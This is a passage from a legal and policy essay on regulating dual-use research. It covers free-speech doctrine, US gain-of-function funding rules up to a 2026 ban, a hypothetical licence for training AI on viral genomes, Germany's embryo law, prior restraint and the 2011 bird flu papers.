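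Gorsuch was writing in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change minors' sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who works only by talking, challenged the ban. The lower courts applied the rational-basis test because they saw the ban as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, reasoning, in a passage quoted in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Chiles v. Salazar and the Limits of Viewpoint Discrimination Doctrine*, that "all she does is speak" and that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that the Court treated words that are part of medical care as the expression of a viewpoint, and so weakened the states' power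 to protect children from harmful therapy.

As The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) observed, the Court hardly discussed compelling interests or narrow tailoring, the formal steps of strict scrutiny. Its finding that Colorado allowed one side of a moral dispute and suppressed the other largely decided the case.

For scientists, the ruling makes it harder for a government to avoid the First Amendment by relabelling a paper as a "product" or a "transfer of technology". It gives less protection to experiments, which usually involve much more than speech. A ban on publishing how to make a pathogen would restrict content without favouring a viewpoint, since it would apply to enthusiasts and alarmists alike. The government would still face strict scrutiny, but not the special hostility the Court showed Colorado.

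Article 52 draws no such line between speech and conduct. Even a containment rule limits freedom of science, so it needs some justification.

### When the danger is in the knowledge

A substantive restriction forbids research because of what it would find out. An incidental restriction governs where, when or how people do research, whatever they hope to learn. A ban on studying how a virus could become more contagious is substantive, and a requirement to do all work on that virus in a sealed laboratory is incidental. American law makes a similar distinction between rules that depend on the content of speech and rules that don't, but the distinction here applies to research whether or not research counts as speech.

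Most safety rules clearly restrict knowledge only incidentally. A ban on an experiment is harder to classify when the government fears both that an altered virus might escape and that the published result might help a murderer. One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the government would still want the ban if the scientist could credibly promise never to share the result. If it would, the ban can be defended as a safety measure. If not, it is a restriction on knowledge and should meet the stricter standard.

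This question is less useful when the danger lies wholly in the content, as Evans and colleagues expect it does in most censorship of dual-use research. They still distinguish between withholding a fact permanently and withholding it temporarily. Scientists who discovered what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin with no known antitoxin agreed to withhold its sequence, then published it in June 2015, after others had found that an existing antitoxin worked. Evans and colleagues call this closer to a restriction on the time and place of speech. It was still a decision about content, but it was tied to the danger and would end when the danger did, which makes it much easier to justify as necessary.

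An incidental rule can also have the same effect as a substantive one. If a government required every experiment on flu transmission to take place in a facility that only two laboratories in the country could afford, most virologists could no longer study the subject, even though no one had forbidden it. A judge who looked only at the rule's wording would miss this. Under Article 52, the burden on researchers would at least count when the judge assessed necessity and balance.

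### Bomb-making instructions and revolutionary pamphlets

These tests leave open which dangers can justify a restriction. A government can truthfully say that revolutionary pamphlets sometimes lead to violence. In *A theory of freedom of expression*, first published in 1972, Scanlon (2009) looked for a principle that would let a state ban instructions for making bombs at home but not revolutionary pamphlets.

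As Evans and colleagues explain the argument, a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens decide for themselves what to believe and which appeals to act on. A government that bans a pamphlet because it might persuade them takes that decision away, so they could reasonably reject such a rule even if it prevented some violence. A ban on bomb-making instructions is more like a restriction on selling explosives. It leaves the decision with citizens, since people who can't find the instructions can still hold any opinion of the government and argue for it in public.

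The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* treats this theory as a limit on the laws a state may make, not as a right that speakers possess. Whether a law is permissible depends on the government's reason for it. For example, a pamphleteer may have to obey a law meant to prevent litter but not one meant to suppress subversive ideas.

Evans and colleagues apply the same principle to research. A state may restrict technical data that would help someone start a pandemic, because all reasonable people, whatever their politics, regard that as a grave danger. But it may not stop a sociologist whose work encourages a protest movement or a climate scientist whose results embarrass a minister. If "danger" is limited in this way, researchers in most fields would know that the rule could never apply to them.

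Evans and colleagues admit that the theory simply treats anyone who approves of indiscriminate killing as unreasonable and excludes them. They answer this objection by arguing that every case for regulating dual-use research makes the same assumption, which seems a fair reply.

A more serious objection is that scientific findings often give people both a means and a reason. Volokh argues that voters cannot judge how to regulate the ingredients of explosives without knowing which chemicals are dangerous and how well the controls on them work. He considers such details as important to the debate as the political arguments based on them. The mousepox paper gave governments a reason not to rely on the smallpox vaccine alone, but it might also have helped someone trying to defeat that vaccine. Scanlon's principle seems to allow a state to suppress the method but not the warning, yet experts may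 not believe the warning without seeing the method. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a different doubt, about whether someone who advises a bank robber is really less responsible than the getaway driver.

The principle also doesn't settle how likely a danger must be. A hostile government could cite the risk of a pandemic, a permitted reason, on very weak evidence. Volokh would restrict only information that could help cause tens of thousands of deaths in one incident, such as an explanation of how to build a biological weapon. He would not ask judges to estimate the probability, because he thinks nobody can. He accepts that the exception might spread to lesser dangers and that secrecy might hamper defenders more than attackers, but he thinks those risks are worth taking. His rule is tolerable if it stays limited to instructions for weapons. For ordinary dual-use research, a test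 based only on the size of a disaster would cover almost as much as the dual-use label does.

Existing American law is much narrower than the ban that Scanlon would permit. The provision in Arthur's case applies only to a teacher who knows what a particular student intends, and a companion provision on distributing bomb-making information requires intent to further a violent crime. In a 1997 report, the U.S. Department of Justice warned that the First Amendment would substantially constrain any indiscriminate ban on such information. A virologist who publishes in a journal to inform colleagues has neither the intent nor the knowledge that these provisions require.

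### Who applies the tests

Evans and colleagues have two proposals for making regulators apply such principles honestly.

They want regulators to be independent of short-term political pressure, as judges are, and staffed so that nobody gains by exaggerating a danger. They cite the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity as an example of what to avoid. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which coordinated the board, was also a main sponsor of research like the ferret experiments, and the government could dismiss board members at will. In 2014, the NIH dismissed the board's remaining original members just as concern about laboratory safety was growing.

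That example illustrates the opposite of their main worry. An agency that funds research has a motive to play down its dangers, so a regulator needs independence from funders as well as from ministers. Even an independent official, whom voters cannot dismiss, would still fear blame for approving a study that caused an epidemic. Requiring regulators to publish every refusal with their reasons might help more, because scientists could then challenge refusals and learn what to expect.

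The other proposal is that more intrusive measures should face stricter review. A regulator would have to meet something like strict scrutiny to suppress a finding, but could meet a lighter standard to withdraw funding. This fits the idea that rights protect people most against coercion, and it encourages officials to try the milder measure first. But a measure's legal form is a poor guide to its severity. Losing a grant inconveniences a company but may close a university laboratory, so the regulator should look at how the measure affects the people concerned.

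### A licence to train on viral genomes

Suppose the EU passed a law requiring a licence to train any AI model on the genomes of viruses that infect humans. A licensing agency could refuse any project it considered unsafe and would have no deadline for deciding. Training without a licence would be a crime. This law is hypothetical, but scientists have proposed controls on some kinds of pathogen data.

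The restriction has a basis in law, but the law is not very clear. About 8% of the human genome comes from ancient viruses, so a cancer researcher who trains a model on human DNA might need a licence. A company might also need one if it trained a chatbot on scientific papers that contain viral sequences. The word "unsafe" could mean almost anything. A court might resolve these doubts by reading the law narrowly.

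The law probably leaves the essence of the freedom intact, because scientists can still study viruses in other ways and apply for a licence. Preventing pandemics is a legitimate aim. Suitability is more debatable, since many viral genomes are already public and developers abroad would not need a licence, but a restriction only has to help achieve its aim. Evans and colleagues argue that the greater the catastrophe, the less fully a restriction has to succeed, and a court would probably accept that here.

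The law fails the necessity test because milder options exist. A hospital might train a small model to sort flu samples into known strains. That model can't design anything, so exempting it would not reduce safety. The post *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity (2025)* describes another milder option, drawn from a report by the US National Academies. A government would decide in advance which developments should trigger which response, instead of imposing blanket restrictions because of hypothetical risks.

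The government could reply that exemptions create loopholes, and that a milder measure counts only if it works equally well. This is a reasonable answer for models that can write new viral sequences, but not for the hospital's model. Even for the more powerful models, the lack of a deadline for the agency's decisions would weigh heavily against the law when the court balanced its benefits against the harm to research. When a new virus appears, laboratories start analysing its genome within days, and an agency that took three months over each application could delay the response to the kind of disaster the law is meant to prevent.

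If Congress passed the same law, it would depart from current practice, which the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes as a mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance. Whether the law survived in court would depend mostly on whether training a model is speech. If a judge saw training as conduct, like running a machine, the law would need only a rational basis and would almost certainly survive. If the judge saw it as speech restricted because of its subject, the law would fail, because a rule that covers hospital flu models is not narrowly drawn.

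A court could also take a position between these two and apply intermediate scrutiny to the licensing law, though it might still strike the law down as too broad. In 2003 the California Supreme Court accepted that the code of a program for unlocking DVDs was protected expression, but treated a ban on publishing it as content-neutral and held that a court could impose one. Volokh, who criticises other parts of that ruling, notes that computer code is partly functional, because a machine can run it without anyone reading it. The same is true of a model's weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models some protection without ruling out regulation, and that a licensing scheme would also have to satisfy administrative law and due process. Intermediate scrutiny seems the best fit for this law, because the government is concerned with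 what the model could do, not with what its developer wants to say.

A narrower law would require a licence only for models that can design new viral sequences and are trained on the most hazardous data, as specified in a published list. The agency would have thirty days to decide. It could refuse a licence only because of a risk of mass death, and a court could review its reasons. The law would expire after three years unless legislators renewed it.

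This version would probably pass the necessity stage under Article 52, so the outcome would depend on the balancing stage. The government would need evidence that the listed data make a model appreciably more dangerous, although a court as cautious as the German one might accept incomplete evidence. In the United States, the narrower law should survive intermediate scrutiny, but its chances under strict scrutiny would be uncertain. Challengers would argue that the government could screen orders for synthetic DNA instead of restricting training, and the government would have to prove that screening alone was not enough. If the agency also tried to stop a developer from publishing a paper about the model, that restriction would probably face strict scrutiny however the court had classified the training, because the paper is plainly speech.

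## Funding bans and prohibited experiments in biology

The United States has no general law against making a virus more dangerous. For more than a decade, the federal government has controlled such research mainly by deciding what to fund. Scientists who are refused public money can look for it elsewhere, whereas a criminal ban stops the work regardless of who pays. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion of state money for it, which they could not have done if the research had been a federal crime.

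Scientists rarely have a right to a particular grant. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1973 that the state must provide money and institutions for free science, but even there a professor cannot normally demand support for a chosen experiment. Funders turn down most applications because they prefer other projects, and the danger of an experiment is at least as good a reason to refuse to fund it.

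Refusing to fund research can still limit scientific freedom. If one government pays for nearly all the research in a field, a scientist who loses its support may have no other source of funding. Stopping a grant halfway does more damage than refusing it at the start, since staff leave and unfinished data may be useless. A government can also threaten to withdraw support for one project unless the recipient gives up another.

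### Money with conditions attached

American courts deal with such leverage under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. In Perry v. Sindermann (1972), a Texas state college declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had publicly criticised its governing board. The Supreme Court held that even if he had no right to the job, the college could not deny it to him as punishment for his speech.

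Every grant has conditions, and most are harmless. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that stopped doctors in federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. It reasoned that the government had simply chosen to fund one activity over another, and that the doctors could say what they liked outside the project. In 2013 it struck down a law that required organisations fighting AIDS abroad with federal money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that condition also governed what they could say in work they paid for themselves. The Court admitted that the line between these two kinds of condition is not always clear, because a government can describe its programme so broadly that almost any condition seems to be part of it.

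Under that distinction, the government may refuse to pay for making a virus more contagious. Its legal position would be weaker if it threatened a university's cancer grants to stop the same experiment in a laboratory funded by a private foundation. Even then, the university would have to show that the condition took away a right, and no court has settled whether an experiment is speech. If Congress could forbid the experiment directly, it could also make stopping it a condition of a grant. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2006, when it upheld a law that withheld money from universities whose law schools restricted military recruiters. The doctrine therefore adds little to whatever protection scientists already have against a ban on laboratory work.

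The right to freedom of the arts and sciences adds more protection when a funding condition restricts publication. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract clause that would have let the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stop Stanford University's scientists from publishing preliminary findings from research on an artificial heart.

The doctrine also protects institutions from retaliation. Science News' *Funding chaos may unravel decades of biomedical research* reports that a federal judge found the government had violated Harvard's freedom of speech by freezing its research grants. The government appealed. The article also covers a separate proposal to favour universities that agreed to change their governance, cap foreign enrolment and freeze tuition. Spreitzer, of the American Council on Education, asked, "How is that tied to your scientific capability?" Her question is also useful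 for assessing dual-use rules, since a duty to train laboratory staff is clearly related to the risks of the funded research, while a tuition freeze is not.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in grant conditions than in criminal laws. In National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley (1998), four performance artists challenged a law that required the agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it awarded grants. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that imprecise criteria do less harm when the government acts as a patron than when it punishes people. But the Court had remarked in Rust v. Sullivan (1991) that universities are so important to free expression that vague or overly broad conditions on their funding could be unconstitutional. A scientist who challenged the current US policy on dangerous research would rely on that remark, and the government would rely on Finley.

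### From a pause to suspended projects

The US government paused funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS research from 2014 until December 2017. A new policy then allowed funding for such work after a special review. BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses* reported that the policy called for "responsible communication" of results but gave no details. Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease expert, questioned what the phrase meant.

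In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, prompted by the Covid-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. It would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had criticised the ferret experiments, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work. In an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he and his co-authors called the rules the clearest in the world for this kind of science and urged Congress to apply them to all such research, whoever funded it.

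The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement came more than ten months late, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules applied in the meantime.

Trump's order also affected projects already under way. In June 2025, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend other such research. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director,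 Matthew Memoli, considered this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list.

Campaigners at Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for research on tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. ASM (2025) and 39 other organisations protested that the suspensions were holding back treatments and tests for infectious diseases.

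A year later, 40 projects were still on hold. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) covered them in *Science*, and the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 carries a translation, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half the projects involved tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually expect to cause a dangerous new epidemic because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, without working directly with a pathogen. NIH has since paused at least several more studies.

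NIH could reasonably defend a pause of a few weeks by saying that it is temporary and that the order covered potential as well as proven danger. That defence is much weaker after a year, particularly since the institute's own experts had already looked at the list and thought some of the projects did not belong on it. The episode fits the prediction by Evans and colleagues that officials will overestimate harm, but a single case cannot show how often they do.

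### Seven outcomes and one condition

The US Government policy dated 20 July 2026, which the White House released eight days later, replaced special review with a funding ban for the most dangerous work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers work on a biological agent that is meant to produce any of seven outcomes, does produce one, or runs a substantial risk of it:

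1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism;
2. disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making the agent resist drugs or other protection, or helping it escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
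7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to at least one critical area or system, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and trade losses for an important farm commodity. Smaller effects, even those on hunting and fishing, can add up.

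The condition about consequences matters a great deal because the rest of the definition is broad. The 2017 and 2024 policies focused on listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic. The new policy covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so even the bacteria that sour milk count as biological agents. Without the condition, the definition would treat making those bacteria more stable the same way as making plague more stable.

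The policy does not specify how likely the harm to society must be, so one reviewer might stop a project over a danger that another would ignore. It does set a rough threshold for deciding whether research "has the potential" to produce an outcome. Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and a remote technical possibility is not enough. A footnote requires reviewers to weigh the harm against any contribution to vaccines and treatments, but leaves open whether a large enough benefit could take a project out of the prohibited category.

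The government may fund research that falls outside the ban but could still lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm, provided it is reviewed first. Reviewers must make sure that the work will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, and the scientist must submit a plan with safeguards and any necessary changes to the experiment. Suppose a team wants to know why some tuberculosis patients stop responding to a drug. If the team plans to produce a resistant strain that could do serious harm, the government cannot fund the work. If resistance is only a possible by-product, the team can change the experiment to prevent it and apply for review. If the team only examines samples from patients who already have resistant tuberculosis, the work probably needs no review.

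Making scientists look for a safer design is the best feature of the policy. It resembles the necessity test in European law.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

Before applying for federal money, a scientist must decide whether the proposed research falls into either category and confirm the decision in writing. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the institution must also make an attestation. If the project might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist assess its risks and benefits. If a funding agency is then interested, it sends the full assessment to a single government-wide review body.

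The review body's members are officials and experts from fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. They should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. Agencies can ask for a decision within 30 days for a declared health or farming emergency, or for work critical to national security.

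Bhattacharya wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer judge their own work, according to the 虎嗅网 translation. The new body partly addresses the objection of Evans and colleagues that NIH sponsored risky research while coordinating the board that advised on it. But the funding agencies set up the body, and it only makes recommendations to them. It must report on those recommendations every year, though the policy does not require it to publish its reasons for each one.

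Most scientists will presumably attest that their work is not dangerous. The review body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of these attestations each year. Scientists must also keep reassessing their research. If an experiment might meet the definition, they must stop it immediately and inform the funder within 24 hours.

A scientist who fails to "recognize and report" such a development can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Even an honest mistake could lead to these penalties. The scientist's institution can face the same penalties, since the government may treat the violation as the institution's own.

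Institutions also risk large damages. Recipients must agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and gives whistleblowers a share. The Act does not punish innocent errors, but a university is unlikely to want to argue in court over what its virologist should have known. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend review for borderline projects, or to discourage them.

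### Computers, private money and late guidance

A federally funded team may design a new biological agent on a computer if no foreign entity of concern is involved, but it may not make the agent if doing so would meet the definition. This distinction is sensible if the worry is an escape from a laboratory, because a computer file cannot infect anyone. It fits less well with the policy's inclusion of information hazards among the possible harms, since a dangerous design is itself information. For now, the White House will only convene a group of officials to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

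Private funding is a larger gap. A company that takes no federal money may pursue any of the seven outcomes unless another law prevents it, such as the rules on laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens. The policy encourages such companies to adopt similar oversight and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of later federal funding. A university with federal life-science grants has to look for dangerous research in all its laboratories and report it annually, whoever funds it. But the policy does not expressly require the university to stop privately funded experiments, which makes the policy easier to defend under the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling.

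The gap makes little sense for safety, because a virus made with private money is just as contagious. A footnote in the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation. The most prominent bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would not do that either, since it also deals with federal funding. A Senate committee approved it 11 to 2, according to *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published while the bill was awaiting a vote in the full Senate.

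Funders can also impose restrictions that the policy does not require. In October 2026, NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers quoted in SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) thought this conflicted with the network's mission. The July ban would probably not apply to such searches, because finding a wild virus does not enhance it. NIH could still restrict them because it was funding the network.

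Much also depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The policy gives them 120 days to issue it in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or will be 16 January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* list of regulatory changes still listed NIH's guidance under future developments. The guidance NIH issued on 13 November was for a separate policy on where grant recipients may buy synthetic DNA.

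The delay prolongs the suspensions because, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects cannot be processed until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is in place. The antibody studies should then have a good chance of resuming, because the ban applies only to research with a biological agent. The tuberculosis projects may have to go through review.

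### Too permissive or too restrictive

The government defends the policy as a decision about its own spending. In the announcement by HHS, the US health department, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the government should "not fund research that could put [the American people] at risk". Bhattacharya, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), argued that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that scientists, institutions and funders must all answer for the risks they take. The US Government says on its web page about the policy that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research or its publication.

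The argument about spending has some merit. A government is more responsible for an outbreak caused by research it funded than for one it failed to prevent, and taxpayers cannot opt out of financing a project. This justifies refusing to fund dangerous research, but not suspending harmless research just because the definition is hard to apply.

The American Society for Microbiology thinks the government has chosen the wrong remedy. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the work safely (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they would not stop someone else from misusing a published result, which is the other argument for a ban.

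Lipsitch's criticism is especially credible because he has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade. In Reardon's report, he said that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The text allows both, since a reviewer who reads "could result" literally can stop almost any study of a serious disease, while one who gives generous weight to future vaccines can approve almost anything. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health had earlier reported that he cautiously supported Trump's 2025 order, while other experts thought its wording could stop pathogen studies with little risk and large benefits.

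Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher, telling Reardon that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. The suspended projects are good evidence that the restrictions have affected harmless work, but they don't show that anyone intended this. In the 虎嗅网 translation, she makes the more practical objection that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. That is a serious problem for a policy that can penalise them for not recognising an unexpected danger. Limiting the five-year penalty to deliberate or reckless failures would remove much of the chilling effect with very little loss of safety.

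### Experiments that are crimes

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes some experiments crimes. Using a human embryo for a purpose that does not serve its preservation, or fertilising a human egg in order to do research on it, carries up to three years in prison. Cloning a human embryo carries up to five years. The bans apply equally to universities, companies and amateurs.

In most of the United States, scientists can legally do research on embryos with private money. Since 1996, Congress has refused to fund research that creates or destroys embryos, and NIH-supported scientists still may not derive stem cells from them, according to the list from Harvard Medical School. NIH has also refused to fund research on fetal tissue from elective abortions since January 2026. An American scientist can therefore use non-federal money to do an experiment that could send a German scientist to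 prison.

The German ban also affected collaboration abroad. A separate law from 2002 lets scientists import embryonic stem cells with a permit, but only for important research that cannot be done by other means, and only if the cells were made before a cut-off date. German scientists who worked with foreign colleagues on newer cells feared prosecution at home. In 2008 parliament moved the cut-off date forward by more than five years and limited criminal liability to cells in Germany.

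Criminal law gives scientists some protections that grant conditions lack. In Germany, courts can punish scientists only if a statute already prohibited what they did and prosecutors prove their guilt. NIH needed neither a statute nor a trial to suspend the tuberculosis projects. But precise definitions can go out of date. The 1990 Act defines an embryo mainly as a fertilised egg, and German lawyers now disagree about whether it covers embryo-like structures grown from stem cells.

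The embryo ban is an imperfect model for restricting dual-use research because it has a different purpose. If an experiment wrongs the embryo, Germany can prevent that wrong within its borders whatever other countries do. A German ban on making a pandemic virus would protect Germans much less if a laboratory abroad could make the same virus. The embryo law shows that a country with a strong guarantee of free research is willing to imprison scientists for an experiment, but it is weak evidence of whether a criminal ban could prevent a pandemic.

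The United States has used criminal law in this way for smallpox. Since 2004, producing or possessing the virus without government authority has carried a minimum sentence of 25 years. Scientists can easily tell whether that law applies to them. The July 2026 definition would be much harder to turn into a crime. A jury would have to decide whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and American courts strike down criminal laws that people cannot reasonably understand. A completed mirror organism would be easier to define than a virus that is too transmissible. According to the 虎嗅网 translation, no government had yet passed a law against making one.

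## Control of publication and of who may take part

Once somebody has done an experiment, it is too late to ban it. If the result could help a murderer, the government can only try to control who learns about it. It might block publication of the paper, ask the researchers to leave something out, or decide who may work in the field.

### Permission to publish

A prior restraint is an official order or licence requirement that stops something from reaching the public. Courts are much more hostile to prior restraint than to punishing unlawful publication afterwards, even when the words are the same. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the US Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance, though it accepted that a government could block publication of troopship sailing dates in wartime. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the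 Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled for the newspapers because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such orders.

When the law punishes publication only afterwards, a writer can still publish and argue the case before a jury, and the public can see whether the words did any harm. Under a prior restraint, an official or a single judge predicts the harm, often in a hurry, and nobody can test the prediction because the words never appear. Refusing permission is also easier than prosecuting, because a prosecutor has to win a trial, whereas a licensing office can stop a paper by not answering the application. In the United States, people who disobey a court order usually can't argue later that it was unconstitutional, although people who break a statute can argue that the statute was.

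European law is less absolute. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the Convention does not forbid prior restraints, but that they are dangerous enough to require the most careful scrutiny, especially when they apply to news, which quickly loses its value. A scientific paper keeps its value longer, but a delay may deprive its authors of credit for a discovery.

Punishment after publication is hardly a workable alternative to preventing the publication of an information hazard, because sending the author to prison doesn't make the method secret again. An American judge faced this problem in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren blocked the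 article, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would be worse than wrongly curtailing the magazine's freedom.

Warren's reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything, since a judge can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a magazine article. He also gave too little weight to the fact that only a state could have built the bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published much of the same information, so no higher court ruled on it. The Supreme Court has still not decided whether a judge may block publication of a scientific paper because it could help cause mass death.

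### Classified or unrestricted

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting useful technology from universities and scientific conferences, which led to a dispute with scientists. President Reagan settled the dispute in September 1985 by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify research if national security requires control. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to company secrets and industrial development.

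Under the directive, an official who is uneasy about a federally funded university project has to classify it or leave it alone, unless a statute provides otherwise. This leaves little room for a vague category of papers that are "sensitive" but not secret. It protects scientists because classifying a project is a drastic step that officials have to justify under the rules for classification. But the directive is only a presidential policy, so another president could withdraw it. It also doesn't cover research that a company pays for and keeps to itself.

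US export rules contain a similar exemption for fundamental research. Evans and colleagues cite a 2017 report that found these rules make it "exceedingly difficult" to control dual-use results if the researchers intend to publish and their funder has not limited their freedom to do so. A university that lets a sponsor veto publication can lose the exemption, and its scientists may then need export licences.

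The July 2026 policy on dangerous research could introduce such limits into biology. The US Government suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, but does not order them to reject any. However, the safety plan that a scientist must agree to before receiving funding can include warning publishers in advance and "other information sharing management". If a funding agency used that phrase to require its approval before each paper is published, it would impose a prior restraint through a grant condition.

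### Two bird flu papers

The first test of American policy on hazardous biology papers was fairly easy. In 2005 the journal *Science* accepted a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, and the newly formed National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity voted unanimously for publication. Evans and colleagues report that the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

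In 2011, two teams funded by NIH submitted papers on how they had made bird flu viruses spread between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team sent its paper to *Nature*. In November, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit key details of the methods. The US health department passed the recommendation on to the journals.

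Anand (2025), in *Blurred lines*, calls this a rare instance of pre-publication censorship in science. Legally it was only a request. Georgetown University professors John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin argued in January 2012 that the request did not violate the First Amendment because it had no legal force and came with no undue inducement or penalty. They thought the government would have broken the law if it had compelled the researchers or journals to withhold the details (article summarised in *Balancing scientific freedom and national security*, 2012). Still, a scientist who depends on NIH grants may find it hard to refuse a request from NIH's parent department.

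The plan was also hard to carry out, because health officials and flu researchers in many countries would have needed the missing details. Nobody found a way to decide who qualified and keep the details from leaking. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted a year. In February most of the experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full.

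The board met again at the end of March and read revised versions of both papers, which explained the benefits for public health more fully and made clearer how dangerous the viruses were. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that officials had designed the meeting's agenda to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

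The government intervened too late to have a good option. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, reviewers and colleagues had read them, and Fouchier had described his main result at a conference. Kraemer and Gostin concluded that research institutions should review such experiments before they begin. In a 2016 report, the board conceded that the government has no authority to order cuts to a publication it does not own or control. The board added that attempts to restrict unclassified information to people who need it had so far failed.

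### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government instead applied export controls to Fouchier's paper. EU rules require a licence to export certain dual-use goods and technology, including technology for working with listed pathogens. Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to *Science* in Washington would count as an export. Fouchier's institution, the Erasmus Medical Center, thought the rules did not apply, because they exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest in April 2012 and received it within days. The institution then went to court over whether he had needed one.

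In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the research was not basic research under the EU rules, because the team had a practical aim, to make the virus spread through the air. It also held that the paper went beyond what was publicly known, even if the separate techniques were familiar. The judges read both exemptions narrowly because the rules are meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

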